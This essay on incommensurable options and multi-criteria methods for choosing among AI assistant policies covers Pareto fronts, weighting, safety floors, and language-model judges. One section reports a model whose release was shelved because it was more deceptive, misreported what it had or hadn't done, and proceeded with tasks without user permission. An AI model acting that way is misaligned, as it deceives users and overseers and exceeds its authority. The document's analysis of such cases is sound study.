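Chang's argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, claims that the argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. Chang had anticipated this objection and denied that the phrase is vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails.

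Vagueness is central to John Broome's account. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "heap" does, and the comparison of B and C is one. It is then indeterminate which of the three usual relations holds, and one more point of safety may leave the pair borderline. So the small-improvement argument fails, because its first and third judgements are indeterminate rather than true. Chang herself accepts that this argument alone doesn't rule out vagueness.

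Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incomparability and parity. His argument uses a series of versions of B, each safer than the last. If there were incomparability or parity, then in one stretch of the series it would be false that C is better and also false that the version of B is better. This stretch would surely not end sharply. Just beyond it would come borderline versions, for which it is still false that C is better but no longer false that the version of B is better. Broome's *collapsing principle* is that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. By this principle, the borderline versions are better than C, and so not borderline after all. A stretch with a vague end is therefore impossible. Many philosophers reject the collapsing principle, and without it the argument fails.

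Chang objects to treating hard comparisons as vague because stipulation doesn't settle them. If a town needs to know whether a borderline hill counts as a mountain, it can stipulate a height, and nobody needs to ask whether the hill was "really" a mountain. If the agency stipulates that C is better than B, how the two compare still seems to be an open question. The cases do feel different in this way, but someone who holds the epistemic view would expect that too.

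Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz offer a further account, which Wang adopts. On this account, there may be several rationally permissible rankings of the same options. One option is better than another if it is higher in every permissible ranking, and two options are incommensurable if one is higher in some permissible rankings and the other is higher in others. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare a torn decision-maker to a jury whose members each hold one of the permissible rankings.

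Suppose the agency considers it permissible to count a point of safety as worth anywhere from 1.25 to 3 points of usefulness. These are its *admissible weights*. B leads C by 12 points of safety, which are worth between 15 and 36 points of usefulness, and C leads B by 20 points of usefulness. B therefore ranks higher on some admissible weights and lower on others, so the two are incommensurable. The same is true of B+ and C, because B+'s 13-point lead in safety is worth between 16.25 and 39 points of usefulness. Once the improved policy's safety score exceeds 96, it ranks above C even on the lowest admissible weight. This account therefore explains why a small improvement to B doesn't make it better than C but a large enough one does.

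This approach can also account for parity, since Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par when it is permissible to prefer either. Its weak point is the boundary of the permissible set. If a weight of 1.25 is permissible, it isn't obvious why 1.24 should not be, so some vagueness may return there.

These accounts suggest different responses. If one policy is best but the agency doesn't know which, further inquiry might identify it. If "better" is vague, the agency may make its standard more precise. On Chang's view, someone who faces options on a par can create a reason to choose one by committing to a feature of it. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply this idea to AI development. Their example is a dispute over facial recognition between Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union, who judged the system's safety by different standards.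 They want people affected by a system to have channels for dissent during design, training and deployment, so that developers don't make such commitments alone.

### Why optimisers miss incommensurability

Wang argues that the usual methods for pursuing several objectives can't distinguish incommensurable pairs of options from other pairs. With a weighted sum, for example, any two policies either tie or one scores higher.

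The small-improvement test shows that a tie in a weighted sum can't represent incommensurability. The agency can make B and C tie by giving safety a weight of 5 and usefulness a weight of 3. Both then total 655, excluding privacy, on which they are equal. But B+ totals 660 and so beats C. Any improvement on a criterion with positive weight breaks such a tie.

The other method, computing the Pareto front, has the opposite fault. It keeps both policies in an incommensurable pair, but it may also keep two equally good policies, or a clearly better policy and a clearly worse one, such as B and F.

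Wang also rejects using a model's randomness to identify hard choices. *Policy entropy* measures how evenly a model spreads probability over its actions. A model that gives two options a 50% chance each has high entropy, but the options might be equal, or the model might lack information about them.

These arguments hold for the methods they describe, but they don't show that a machine could never detect incommensurability. Wang himself sketches a design with several sets of weights, which a later section discusses. His claim that all current AI agents fail is less well supported for language models, which can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that a language model doing this is playing the part of a decision-maker by predicting text, and that no study has shown one distinguishing incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. But a lack of studies is weaker evidence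 that language models can't do this than his argument about weighted sums is for the methods that use them.

He derives three problems for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions and values.

- **Blockage.** Experts might agree, with full certainty, that no single weighting of efficiency and fairness is correct. A system that needs one exact weighting can't match their view. This differs from moral disagreement or uncertainty, because the experts neither disagree nor doubt.
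- **Untrustworthiness.** If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, people would have suspected that something was wrong with him. They may likewise hesitate to delegate serious choices to a system that never finds a choice hard.
- **Unreliability.** Somebody who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked at random, or may have formed a preference through reflection. A record of the choice doesn't reveal which, so a system that learns from such records may attribute to her a preference she never had.

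Blockage is the most serious of the three, because it affects any system whose designers must set exact weights but believe that none are correct. The appeal to trust is weaker. As Wang acknowledges, people have long relied on ordinary computer programs that can't identify hard choices either. He answers that AI agents do more general work under less supervision. But trust in a self-driving car probably depends more on its accident record than on whether it can identify hard choices, and a car that stopped to consult its passenger at every hard choice would be dangerous.

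Identifying a hard choice wouldn't resolve it. Wang uses "resolve" only for coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as the student might by deciding what sort of person to be. He argues that present AI agents can't revise their own objectives in this way, and that it may be unwise to let them.

### Training on forced choices

The unreliability problem matters in practice because developers commonly collect preferences by showing a person two answers from a language model and asking which is better. They then fit a *reward model*, which scores each answer, and use the scores to train the language model further. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the person usually has no way to answer that she finds the two incomparable. If she sees the same pair twice, she may pick differently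 each time. They prove that she will then appear less than fully rational to a system that assumes she can rank everything.

A small calculation shows what this does to the scores. Suppose a woman always picks B+ over B, but picks at random when either of them is paired with C. The standard Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that she picks x over y as

1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))),

where r is the reward. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.76 for B+, 0 for C and −0.76 for B.

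| Comparison | Her choices | The fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B+ over B | 100% | 82% |
| B+ over C | 50% | 68% |
| C over B | 50% | 68% |

The model is wrong about all three pairs, and it ranks C above B although she has no such preference. If the developer had replaced B+ with C+ (81, 85, 70), a slightly safer version of C, the same calculation would have ranked B above C. The apparent preference depends on which improved version was in the data.

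Wang doubts that offering respondents an "incomparable" button would work at scale, because they would have to distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, which takes conceptual training. Relying on a few trained experts would make the data less representative.

Developers could avoid part of this difficulty by asking respondents to make more comparisons rather than apply more concepts. A respondent who is indifferent between B and C should consistently pick B+, a slightly improved B, over C, whereas one who finds B and C incommensurable should keep wavering between B+ and C. Repeated choices can therefore distinguish incommensurability from equality, contrary to what Wang suggests about behavioural data, but not from uncertainty. A developer who pools many people's choices also has to check that individuals waver, since a population divided evenly between firm supporters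 of B and of C would also produce a 50% split.

### Keeping the front and postponing the choice

A developer might avoid giving each policy a single score by keeping all the non-dominated policies. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, considers this an improvement over a weighted sum but argues that it only defers the problem, because the system has to select one policy when it acts. It can use an implicit weighting, which brings back the common measure that keeping the whole set was supposed to avoid. It can pick arbitrarily, which in Spizzirri's view abandons the claim that its choice is aligned with human values. Or it can ask a person each time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions.

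Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Spizzirri's example is a content-moderation system that must balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy.

He is right that a Pareto front doesn't select a policy, but he underrates each of the three ways of choosing one. Berlin's claim is about values, and the case of F and B shows that options can have a clear order even when the values they serve don't. An arbitrary pick between B and C need not be misaligned if both are permissible, though it would be if F were also on the list. An agency can use one weighting to make a decision without claiming that no other weighting was permissible. Human judgement is practical when people choose a general rule in advance.

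Wang describes a case of this kind, in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States and measured outcomes including total deaths and regional differences in access. They identified the rules that others dominated and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers adopt a rule, it ranks patients automatically for each available liver, without a new value judgement. The agency could choose an assistant in the same way, but new kinds of conflict after deployment would require further decisions.

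### Swapping down to a dominated policy

Someone who finds options incommensurable needs a rule about which choices are permissible. Andersson and Herlitz report that Amartya Sen proposes allowing any option unless an available alternative is better. This rule works well for single choices but can go wrong in a series of choices.

Suppose one official replaces B with C, since C is not worse. A year later, when B is no longer available, her successor replaces C with A (90, 60, 70). This is also permissible, because A scores 10 points higher than C on safety, which is worth up to 30 points of usefulness under the agency's admissible weights, and C scores only 25 points higher on usefulness. The agency has now moved from B to A, losing 2 points of safety and 5 of usefulness and gaining nothing. If a vendor then offers B again for a fee, the agency may pay to get back the policy it started with.

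Each official used an admissible weighting, but no single weighting supports both swaps. Replacing B with C is acceptable only if a point of safety is worth at most 5/3 points of usefulness, and replacing C with A is acceptable only if it is worth at least 5/2.

Philosophers have proposed several remedies. A *resolute* chooser makes a plan and keeps to it, so the agency would decide at the start not to go from C to A. Andersson and Herlitz ask why it would be irrational to revise the plan later if A is still not worse than C. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her own later choices and works backwards from them. If the agency expects its next official to pick A over C, it should refuse to give up B for C. But this can rule out C, a policy that was not worse than any other.

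The *Caprice Rule*, debated in the LessWrong discussion *why not subagents*, guards against the loss by making later choices depend on earlier ones. In its usual form, the rule forbids taking an option worse than one the agent has turned down. An agency that has turned down B may not take A. Its preferences stay incomplete because it can still choose either way between B and C. Some contributors argue that such agents will tend to complete their preferences, and a defender of the rule accepts that the agent must also look ahead to avoid some losses.

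The rule oddly allows an agency that never had B to replace C with A but forbids this to an agency that gave up B, even though both now have the same options. Still, the agency that gave up B loses nothing by its own standards if it stays with C, since C is not worse than A. A public body can follow the rule by keeping a record of rejected policies and checking new proposals against it. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley likewise argues that someone with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time, but suggests that preferring an option and being permitted to choose it are less directly linked than theorists usually assume.

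Andersson and Herlitz show that always using a secondary criterion to choose between incommensurable policies can create a cycle. Suppose the agency picks the cheaper policy whenever two are incommensurable, and that A is the cheapest, followed by C and then B. It picks C over B and A over C on cost, but B over A because B is better on the main criteria. With all three available, it discards A because B is better, then picks C because it is cheaper than B. With only A and C available, it picks A, so removing B changes its choice even though it wasn't going to choose B.

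### Opaque sweetening

Another difficulty arises when the agency doesn't know which of two incommensurable policies it will get. The agency's preferences about B, B+, C and C+ are what Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls "insensitive to mild sweetening". Suppose two suppliers make offers whose contents depend on the same fair coin toss.

| Offer | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | B+ (93, 65, 70) | C+ (81, 85, 70) |
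| Right | C (80, 85, 70) | B (92, 65, 70) |

The left offer dominates in expected scores, with (87, 75, 70) against (86, 75, 70) for the right offer. But neither offer dominates the other in either state. The agency compares B+ with C if the coin lands heads and C+ with B if it lands tails, and both pairs are incommensurable under its admissible weights.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agency must prefer the left offer. Each offer gives an even chance of some version of B and an even chance of some version of C, but the left offer has the better version of each. The left offer therefore *stochastically dominates* the right one, meaning that for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to yield something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. Under this principle, it doesn't matter which result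 goes with heads and which with tails. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends the same conclusion.

The opposing argument is that once the agency knows how the coin landed, it will have no preference for the left supplier's policy over the right supplier's, whatever the result. Since it can be sure of this before the toss, it seems permissible to have no preference now. Miriam Schoenfield and others have defended this view. She reasons that if final outcomes are what matter, a preference for the left offer has no purpose, because it won't bring about an outcome that the agency prefers.

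Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't always adopt the attitudes we know we would have with full information. Suppose one offer gives B+ on heads and B on tails, and another gives B on heads and B+ on tails. The agency will certainly prefer one to the other after the toss, but it should still be indifferent before the toss.

They also reject the idea that a state counts for nothing whenever its two outcomes are incommensurable. With three equally likely states, it produces a cycle:

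| Offer | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | B+ | C | B |
| G₂ | B | B+ | C |
| G₃ | C | B | B+ |

The only difference between G₁ and G₂ that the agency can rank is in state 1, where B+ is better than B, so G₁ would be better than G₂. By the same reasoning, G₂ would be better than G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ would be better than G₁ because of state 3.

Their alternative is to add up the considerations for each offer instead of the overall preferences in each state. On usefulness, the right offer leads by 20 points on heads and the left by 20 on tails, so these leads cancel out. On safety, the left leads by 13 on heads and the right by 11 on tails, which favours the left. The left offer therefore comes out ahead on every admissible weighting, since each gives safety a positive weight.

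They also have an argument that doesn't require adding scores. It uses a reversed version of the right offer, which gives B on heads and C on tails. The left offer beats this version in both states, giving B+ instead of B and C+ instead of C. If the agency is indifferent between the right offer and its reversal, it must therefore prefer the left offer to the right one.

They defend that indifference against opponents by introducing a policy Z that is worse than both B and C on every criterion. When one outcome is clearly worse than the other, it shouldn't matter which comes with heads and which with tails. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the offer (B, C, Z) gives B in the first, C in the second and Z in the third. Exchanging B and Z gives (Z, C, B), then exchanging Z and C gives (C, Z, B), and then exchanging Z and B gives (C, B, Z). Each exchange involves Z and one other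 policy, so each leaves the agency indifferent, provided the agency may ignore the state whose outcome hasn't changed. The first and last offers differ only in that B and C have changed places, so if indifference is transitive, the agency should be indifferent to that exchange too.

The argument depends on transitivity and on the *sure-thing principle*, which is to ignore states where the options have identical outcomes. Both are plausible, but accepting the case for the left offer means giving up another plausible condition. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Ryan Doody proves that no decision theory for incomplete preferences can meet a handful of plausible conditions together. Andersson and Herlitz summarise the result as showing that we can't keep both a dominance principle and transitivity.

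Francis and Gustafsson go further in an example about jobs. One job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. Another is an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the first job is better on both averages, and they think one may prefer it to the gamble even without preferring it to either of the gamble's outcomes. This reasoning relies on averages, so it assumes that each extra dollar and each extra day has a constant value whatever the rest of the package. The argument for the left offer in the coin toss doesn't depend on that assumption, because each of its outcomes is the same as the corresponding outcome of the right offer with an extra point of safety.

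Philosophers on the other side generally hold that the agency may take either offer. Neither side considers choosing the left offer a mistake, so the agency can choose it without settling the dispute.

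## Choosing among policies that do not dominate one another

F was one point more useful than B but 62 points less safe. Suppose its developer has fixed the safety problems, so that F now scores (85, 72, 70). The agency's non-dominated set then has four members.

| Policy | Safety | Usefulness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 92 | 65 | 70 |
| C | 80 | 85 | 70 |
| D (refuses almost everything) | 99 | 5 | 95 |
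| F | 85 | 72 | 70 |

Dominance does not rank any two of these policies. To choose one on its merits, the agency has to make an assumption about how the criteria trade off, and each of the usual methods relies on a different assumption.

### Weighted sums

An agency that relies on a weighted sum assumes that it knows how many points of usefulness a point of safety is worth, and that this number is the same however high or low the scores are.

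B and C have the same privacy score, so only safety and usefulness matter between them. Let t be safety's share of the weight that these two criteria carry together. B's lead over C is then

12t − 20(1 − t) = 32t − 20,

so B wins only if safety's share is above 62.5%. Like the plain totals earlier, this threshold would change if the agency rescaled a criterion.

No weighting of the two criteria selects F, even though F lies between B and C on both. F beats B only if safety's share of the weight is below 50%, and it beats C only if that share is above about 72%.

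If the agency can use a lottery, it has a good reason not to choose F. A lottery that selects B with probability 5/12 and C with probability 7/12 has expected scores of (85, 76.7, 70), so it dominates F in expectation. The agency could get the same average scores by sending five enquiries in twelve to B and the rest to C. But if it has to give everybody the same assistant, the lottery will leave it with either B or C, and it may reasonably prefer F to that gamble.

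The earlier theorem about lotteries is a case of the supporting-weights theorem, which holds for any *convex* set of score vectors, meaning one that contains every mixture of any two of its members. If x is a non-dominated vector in such a set, some weights that are non-negative and not all zero give it the highest weighted sum. The proof has three steps:

1. Take all the vectors, attainable or not, that are better than x on every criterion. They form a convex set, and none of them is attainable, because x is non-dominated.
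2. A flat boundary (a line for two criteria, a plane for three) can separate two convex sets that have no point in common. The direction at right angles to this boundary gives the weights. None is negative, because the set of better vectors extends without limit in the direction of higher scores.
3. No attainable vector has a higher weighted sum than any of the better vectors. Some of those lie as close to x as we like, so no attainable vector has a higher sum than x.

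F can be non-dominated without winning under any weights because the four policies alone don't form a convex set. As an earlier section showed, a dominated policy is never selected under positive weights, but it can be when some weights are zero. If D were unavailable and privacy had all the weight, A would tie with B, even though B dominates A.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used a weighted sum to compare packages of measures against harms from generative AI. Each package's score was

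αM − βC + γD,

where M is the expected reduction in harm, C the cost and D the public's support for the measures. Members of the public had proposed 31 measures against political manipulation, which can be combined in more than two billion ways, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the better packages.

The algorithm selected only a few cheap and popular measures when the criteria had equal weights, but it selected many when reducing harm had more weight. The amount of regulation it recommended therefore depended heavily on the weights, which have to come from outside the data. The inputs were also rough, because a language model estimated the reduction in harm by rating short stories about the future, and the researchers estimated the costs themselves.

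One measure was government legal action against news organisations that spread fake news. It received a cost score of 4, on a scale that otherwise ran from 1 to 3, because at least one expert considered it legally or technically unworkable. In a weighted sum, a large enough weight on reducing harm can outweigh even this score.

### Floors

A *floor* is a minimum score that a policy must reach to be eligible. It can exclude a policy regardless of its other merits, but the agency still needs a way to choose among the remaining policies. Suppose the agency chooses the most useful one.

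| Safety floor | Choice | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or lower | C | 85 |
| above 80, up to 85 | F | 72 |
| above 85, up to 92 | B | 65 |
| above 92, up to 99 | D | 5 |
| above 99 | none | |

A floor of 90 therefore selects B, and a floor of 95 selects D. A floor of 85 selects F, which no weighted sum could select.

A safety floor rests on the premise that no gain in usefulness can make up for a safety score below it, and that extra safety above it has no value. This is reasonable if the law sets a minimum, but it is harder to defend for scores near the floor. Raising the floor from 92 to 93 changes the choice to a policy with 7 more points of safety, 25 more of privacy and 60 fewer of usefulness. An agency that sets the floor after seeing the scores is in effect choosing the policy directly, while one that sets it beforehand may unknowingly commit itself to D.

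Adding a usefulness floor of 50 would rule out D. Combined with a safety floor of 95, it would rule out every option. The agency would then have to keep its present arrangements, commission a better assistant, or openly lower one of the floors. Floors can also apply to groups of people, as a later section discusses.

#### Floors when scores are uncertain

A policy's measured score can be above the floor even when its true score is below it. If B passed 92% of 500 safety items, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound for its true score is almost exactly 90, so B only just clears a floor of 90.

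Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a test of this kind into the training of language models:

1. Use people's judgements to train one model that scores how helpful a response is and another that scores how harmful it is. The harm score is the response's *cost*.
2. Split the available prompts into a training set and a test set.
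3. On the training set, make the assistant as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost, plus a margin for error, below a limit. The margin is deliberately large, because repeated checks against the same data make the assistant look safer than it is.
4. On the test set, calculate an upper confidence bound for the average cost.
5. Return the assistant if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

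Suppose the limit is 0 and the average cost over 400 test prompts is −0.10, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% upper bound is about −0.10 + 1.65 × 1.5/√400 = 0.02, which is above the limit, so the assistant fails. With the same average and standard deviation over 1,600 prompts, the bound would be about −0.04 and the assistant would pass. A safe assistant can therefore fail because the developer tested it on too few prompts.

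With a 95% bound, the procedure has at most about a 5% chance of returning an assistant whose true average harm score is over the limit. This guarantee applies only to the harm model's scores on prompts like those in the test. People might still find the responses harmful, and a rare response could be very harmful. Chittepu and colleagues tried the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods.

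#### A model that did not meet the bar

OpenAI appears to have applied a floor in September 2026, when it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model fell short of OpenAI's standard on tests of how well a system does what people want. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

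The model was better in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* mentions less "model laziness", a tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. Neither the new model nor its predecessor dominates the other, so the strict Pareto rule does not determine whether to replace one with the other.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves "a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The word "bar" suggests a floor, but none of these reports specifies its level. OpenAI would have made the same decision under a rule that no new model may be less honest than the last, or under a weighted sum with a large weight on honesty. Telling these rules apart would require other cases,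 such as a model that is less honest than its predecessor but still above a published minimum.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model produces better documents, is more efficient and scored higher than a rival on a benchmark of professional work. The article doesn't cover honesty or staying within its authority, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra dominates the earlier models.

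### Strict priority

Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, the agency ranks its criteria by importance and compares two policies on the most important criterion on which they differ. If safety comes first, the agency chooses D. This assumes that even the smallest gain in safety is worth any loss of usefulness and privacy.

Measured scores seldom tie exactly, so lower-ranked criteria rarely affect the choice, and random error in the first criterion can decide it. The agency could reduce this problem by treating safety scores in the same ten-point band as tied. A, B and D would then tie in the nineties, and B would win on usefulness. Here, the bands would have the same effect as a safety floor of 90.

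Most people who say that safety comes first don't need so strong a premise. If usefulness and privacy have equal weights, D already has the highest weighted sum once a point of safety is worth more than five points of either. So an agency that accepts weighted sums with those two weights equal, but would not choose D, must value a point of safety at no more than five points of either.

### Verdicts that hold for every admissible weighting

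An agency may doubt that any exact weighting of the criteria is correct and still consider some weightings unreasonable. It can then prefer one policy to another only when that policy scores higher under every weighting it has not ruled out.

Suppose the agency allows safety anywhere from 55% to 70% of the combined weight of safety and usefulness. B trails C by 2.4 points at 55% and leads by 2.4 points at 70%, so the range doesn't settle the choice between them. But F trails B by 0.7 to 2.8 points and C by 0.4 to 3.1 points, so it loses to both under every weighting in this range, even though neither dominates it. This method assumes less than a single weighted sum does, because the agency has to defend only a range of weights.

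The same test works for any number of criteria. Let x be the list of one policy's leads over another, and let W be the set of admissible weights w. The agency calculates

the minimum of w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ over all w in W, and the maximum of the same sum.

If the minimum is above zero, the first policy scores higher under every set of weights in W. If the maximum is below zero, the second policy does. Otherwise, the test does not rank the two policies. When linear constraints define W, such as "safety gets at least 20% of the weight", each calculation is a *linear program*, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

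Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, use this test to find which verdicts a set of criteria supports. The test comes from robust ordinal regression, a method that Salvatore Greco, Vincent Mousseau and Roman Słowiński published in 2008. In that method, a preference is *necessary* if it holds under every admissible way of valuing the options. Enlarging the set of admissible weights can remove verdicts but cannot add or reverse them. Each weight needs a minimum above zero. If safety and usefulness could both have zero weight, B's smallest lead over A would be zero, and the test would give no verdict even though B dominates A.

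Officials who can't state a range of weights can compare simpler cases, and the agency can work out which weights fit their answers. If they would give up 8 points of usefulness to gain 4 of safety, then safety's share of the weight, t, must satisfy 4t > 8(1 − t), which puts it above two-thirds. B is better than C under every weighting between that and the upper limit of 70%. The officials' answer is still a value judgement, but it may be easier than choosing weights directly.

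Wang proposes an AI agent that works similarly, with several reward models that each have their own exact weights. The agent prefers an option if all the models favour it, is indifferent if they all rate two options equal, and classifies the choice as hard if they disagree. If one model's weight were 55% and another's 70%, the agent would classify the choice between B and C as hard, even if B's safety improved by one point.

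Wang distinguishes this design, in which there is no correct set of weights to discover, from robust optimisation, which assumes that a correct set exists but treats the weights as uncertain. A common form of robust optimisation chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. Leaving privacy aside, B's lowest weighted score in the range is 79.9 and C's is 81.5, so this method chooses C, while Wang's agent reports that the choice is hard.

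For weighted sums, a few exact models can replace a continuous range, provided they include its extremes. But if two policies differ on only two criteria, and each is better on one, at most one division of the weight between those criteria makes the policies equal. Models that divide the weight differently can therefore never agree that the two are equally good, even when a person would be indifferent. Wang presents the design as a concept and hasn't tested it.

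### AI judges that supply their own trade-off

Developers often use language models as judges to compare two responses on a list of criteria. If each response is better on some criteria and nobody has said how to trade off the criteria, a judge that names a winner has added a premise about how to weigh them. Pan and colleagues call this *silent value completion* when the judge doesn't disclose the premise, and they built TradeoffBench to measure how often it happens.

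The benchmark has 4,200 pairs of responses to simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units. Each response passes or fails on correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. One response dominates in 2,566 pairs, and the two are equal in 289. In the remaining 1,345, each response passes a criterion that the other fails.

In the main test, the judges received the strict Pareto rule and a list showing which response was ahead on each criterion, so they didn't have to read the responses. The instructions forbade weights, priorities and majority voting, and provided separate labels for equality and for conflict. Pan and colleagues tested six open-weight models as judges, with any reasoning mode switched off, and repeated the test with the two responses in reverse order.

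| Judge | Conflicts where it named a winner | Conflicts where it named the same winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |

All six judges were right on every pair with dominance or equality, but some of their errors on conflicts came from the order of presentation. GLM-4-9B chose whichever response came first in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts. Across the judges, in all 577 cases where a judge named the same winner in both orders, that winner was ahead on more criteria. These stable choices matched the majority rule that the instructions had forbidden, although this doesn't show how the models arrived at them.

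Reasoning nearly eliminated the errors. Pan and colleagues turned on reasoning in three models and tested them on all 243 possible patterns of wins, losses and ties on five criteria, in several formats. When each option won on at least one criterion, the models named an overall winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. They were also right in all 3,402 judgements of dominance and equality, so they weren't simply declining to choose.

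Judging from the text of the responses was harder. Three reasoning models read 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, giving 400 judgements per model. With the strict Pareto rule in the prompt, Qwen3-8B named a winner in 84 judgements, Qwen3.8-27B in 31 and the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol in none. When the prompt didn't say how to handle conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 judgements. In 119 of the 400 judgements (29.8%), it named a winner without stating the premise it needed.

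The prompt didn't forbid a choice in those cases, so GPT-6.1-sol wasn't disobeying an instruction. But a reader of the verdict couldn't tell which criterion the model had treated as less important. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, which may explain part of the difference.

Even a judge that applies the Pareto rule perfectly needs the right scores. Pan and colleagues tested judges on 23 pairs of responses from MultiPref, a collection of human judgements. In each pair, all four human raters agreed on which response was ahead on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and the criteria favoured different responses. With the strict Pareto rule in the prompt, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements, and three other reasoning models did so in 54% to 86% of theirs. Each winner dominated on the judge's own scores, so the judges had followed the rule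 but disagreed with the human raters about which response was ahead on the criteria.

### How well the verdicts match people's choices

Pan and colleagues then removed the AI judges and applied the strict Pareto rule directly to human scores from MultiPref. They compared each verdict with one rater's overall choice. When the criterion scores came from that same rater, the verdict contradicted the rater's choice in 16 of 2,707 comparisons, or 0.6%. When the scores were averages from the other three raters, the verdict contradicted the choice in 780, or 28.8%. Using the scores of just one other rater produced a similar increase, so averaging wasn't the cause.

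The 0.6% may be artificially low, since people can adjust their criterion scores to fit an overall impression. The 28.8% is a reason for caution when acting on behalf of others. Even if one assistant dominates another on an auditor's scores, a particular user may prefer the dominated one because that user would have scored them differently.

Another collection, HUMAINE, illustrates the use of admissible weights to extend the Pareto rule. People compared AI models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety, and also named an overall winner. One model dominated the other in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons, far above the 12.5% expected for four independent criteria without ties. When one model dominated and the person had named a winner, the dominant model differed from the person's choice 0.9% of the time.

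Pan and colleagues added the premise that each of the four criteria has between 20% and 40% of the weight. If one model is better on three criteria and the other is better on the fourth, the three have at least 60% of the weight, so the first model wins. If one model is better on two criteria, the other is better on one, and they tie on the last, the two criteria may have only 40% of the weight between them. The one opposing criterion can also have 40%, so the premise does not determine which model wins.

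The premise settled another 756 comparisons, or 2.5% of the total. These verdicts contradicted the person's choice 3.9% of the time, about four times the rate for dominance. Some users would accept that rate, which is still low, but others might want to protect safety. When Pan and colleagues allowed trust and safety to carry up to 55% of the weight, with a minimum of 10% for each criterion, the 238 cases where trust and safety alone favoured the other model became undecided again.

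An added premise led to more errors in MultiPref. The researchers inferred each rater's admissible weights from up to four of the rater's earlier choices between conflicting responses. For 2 of the 80 raters, no weights fitted the choices. For the rest, the inferred weights settled 110 more comparisons. Of the 106 verdicts that could be checked against a definite choice, 16 (15.1%) were wrong. The error rate over all verdicts was about 1.2%, so an overall rate can obscure how much less reliable the added verdicts are.

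### Letting the criteria vote

The agency could avoid weights by treating each criterion as a voter, with one policy beating another if it is ahead on more criteria. It would then choose D, which beats every other policy by two votes to one because it leads on both safety and privacy. The premise is that all criteria count equally and that the size of a lead doesn't matter. D's 60-point deficit against B in usefulness therefore counts no more than its 7-point lead in safety.

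The result also depends on how finely the agency divides its criteria. If it scored usefulness separately for benefits, permits and taxes, and C led D on all three, C would beat D by three criteria to two.

With three or more policies, majority voting can produce a cycle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from HELM MMLU, a benchmark that scores language models on 57 subjects. On formal logic, three models rank as follows:

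| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity, so the three models form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles using different sets of three metrics and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles can therefore arise in most subjects, but this doesn't show that most sets of three models form one.

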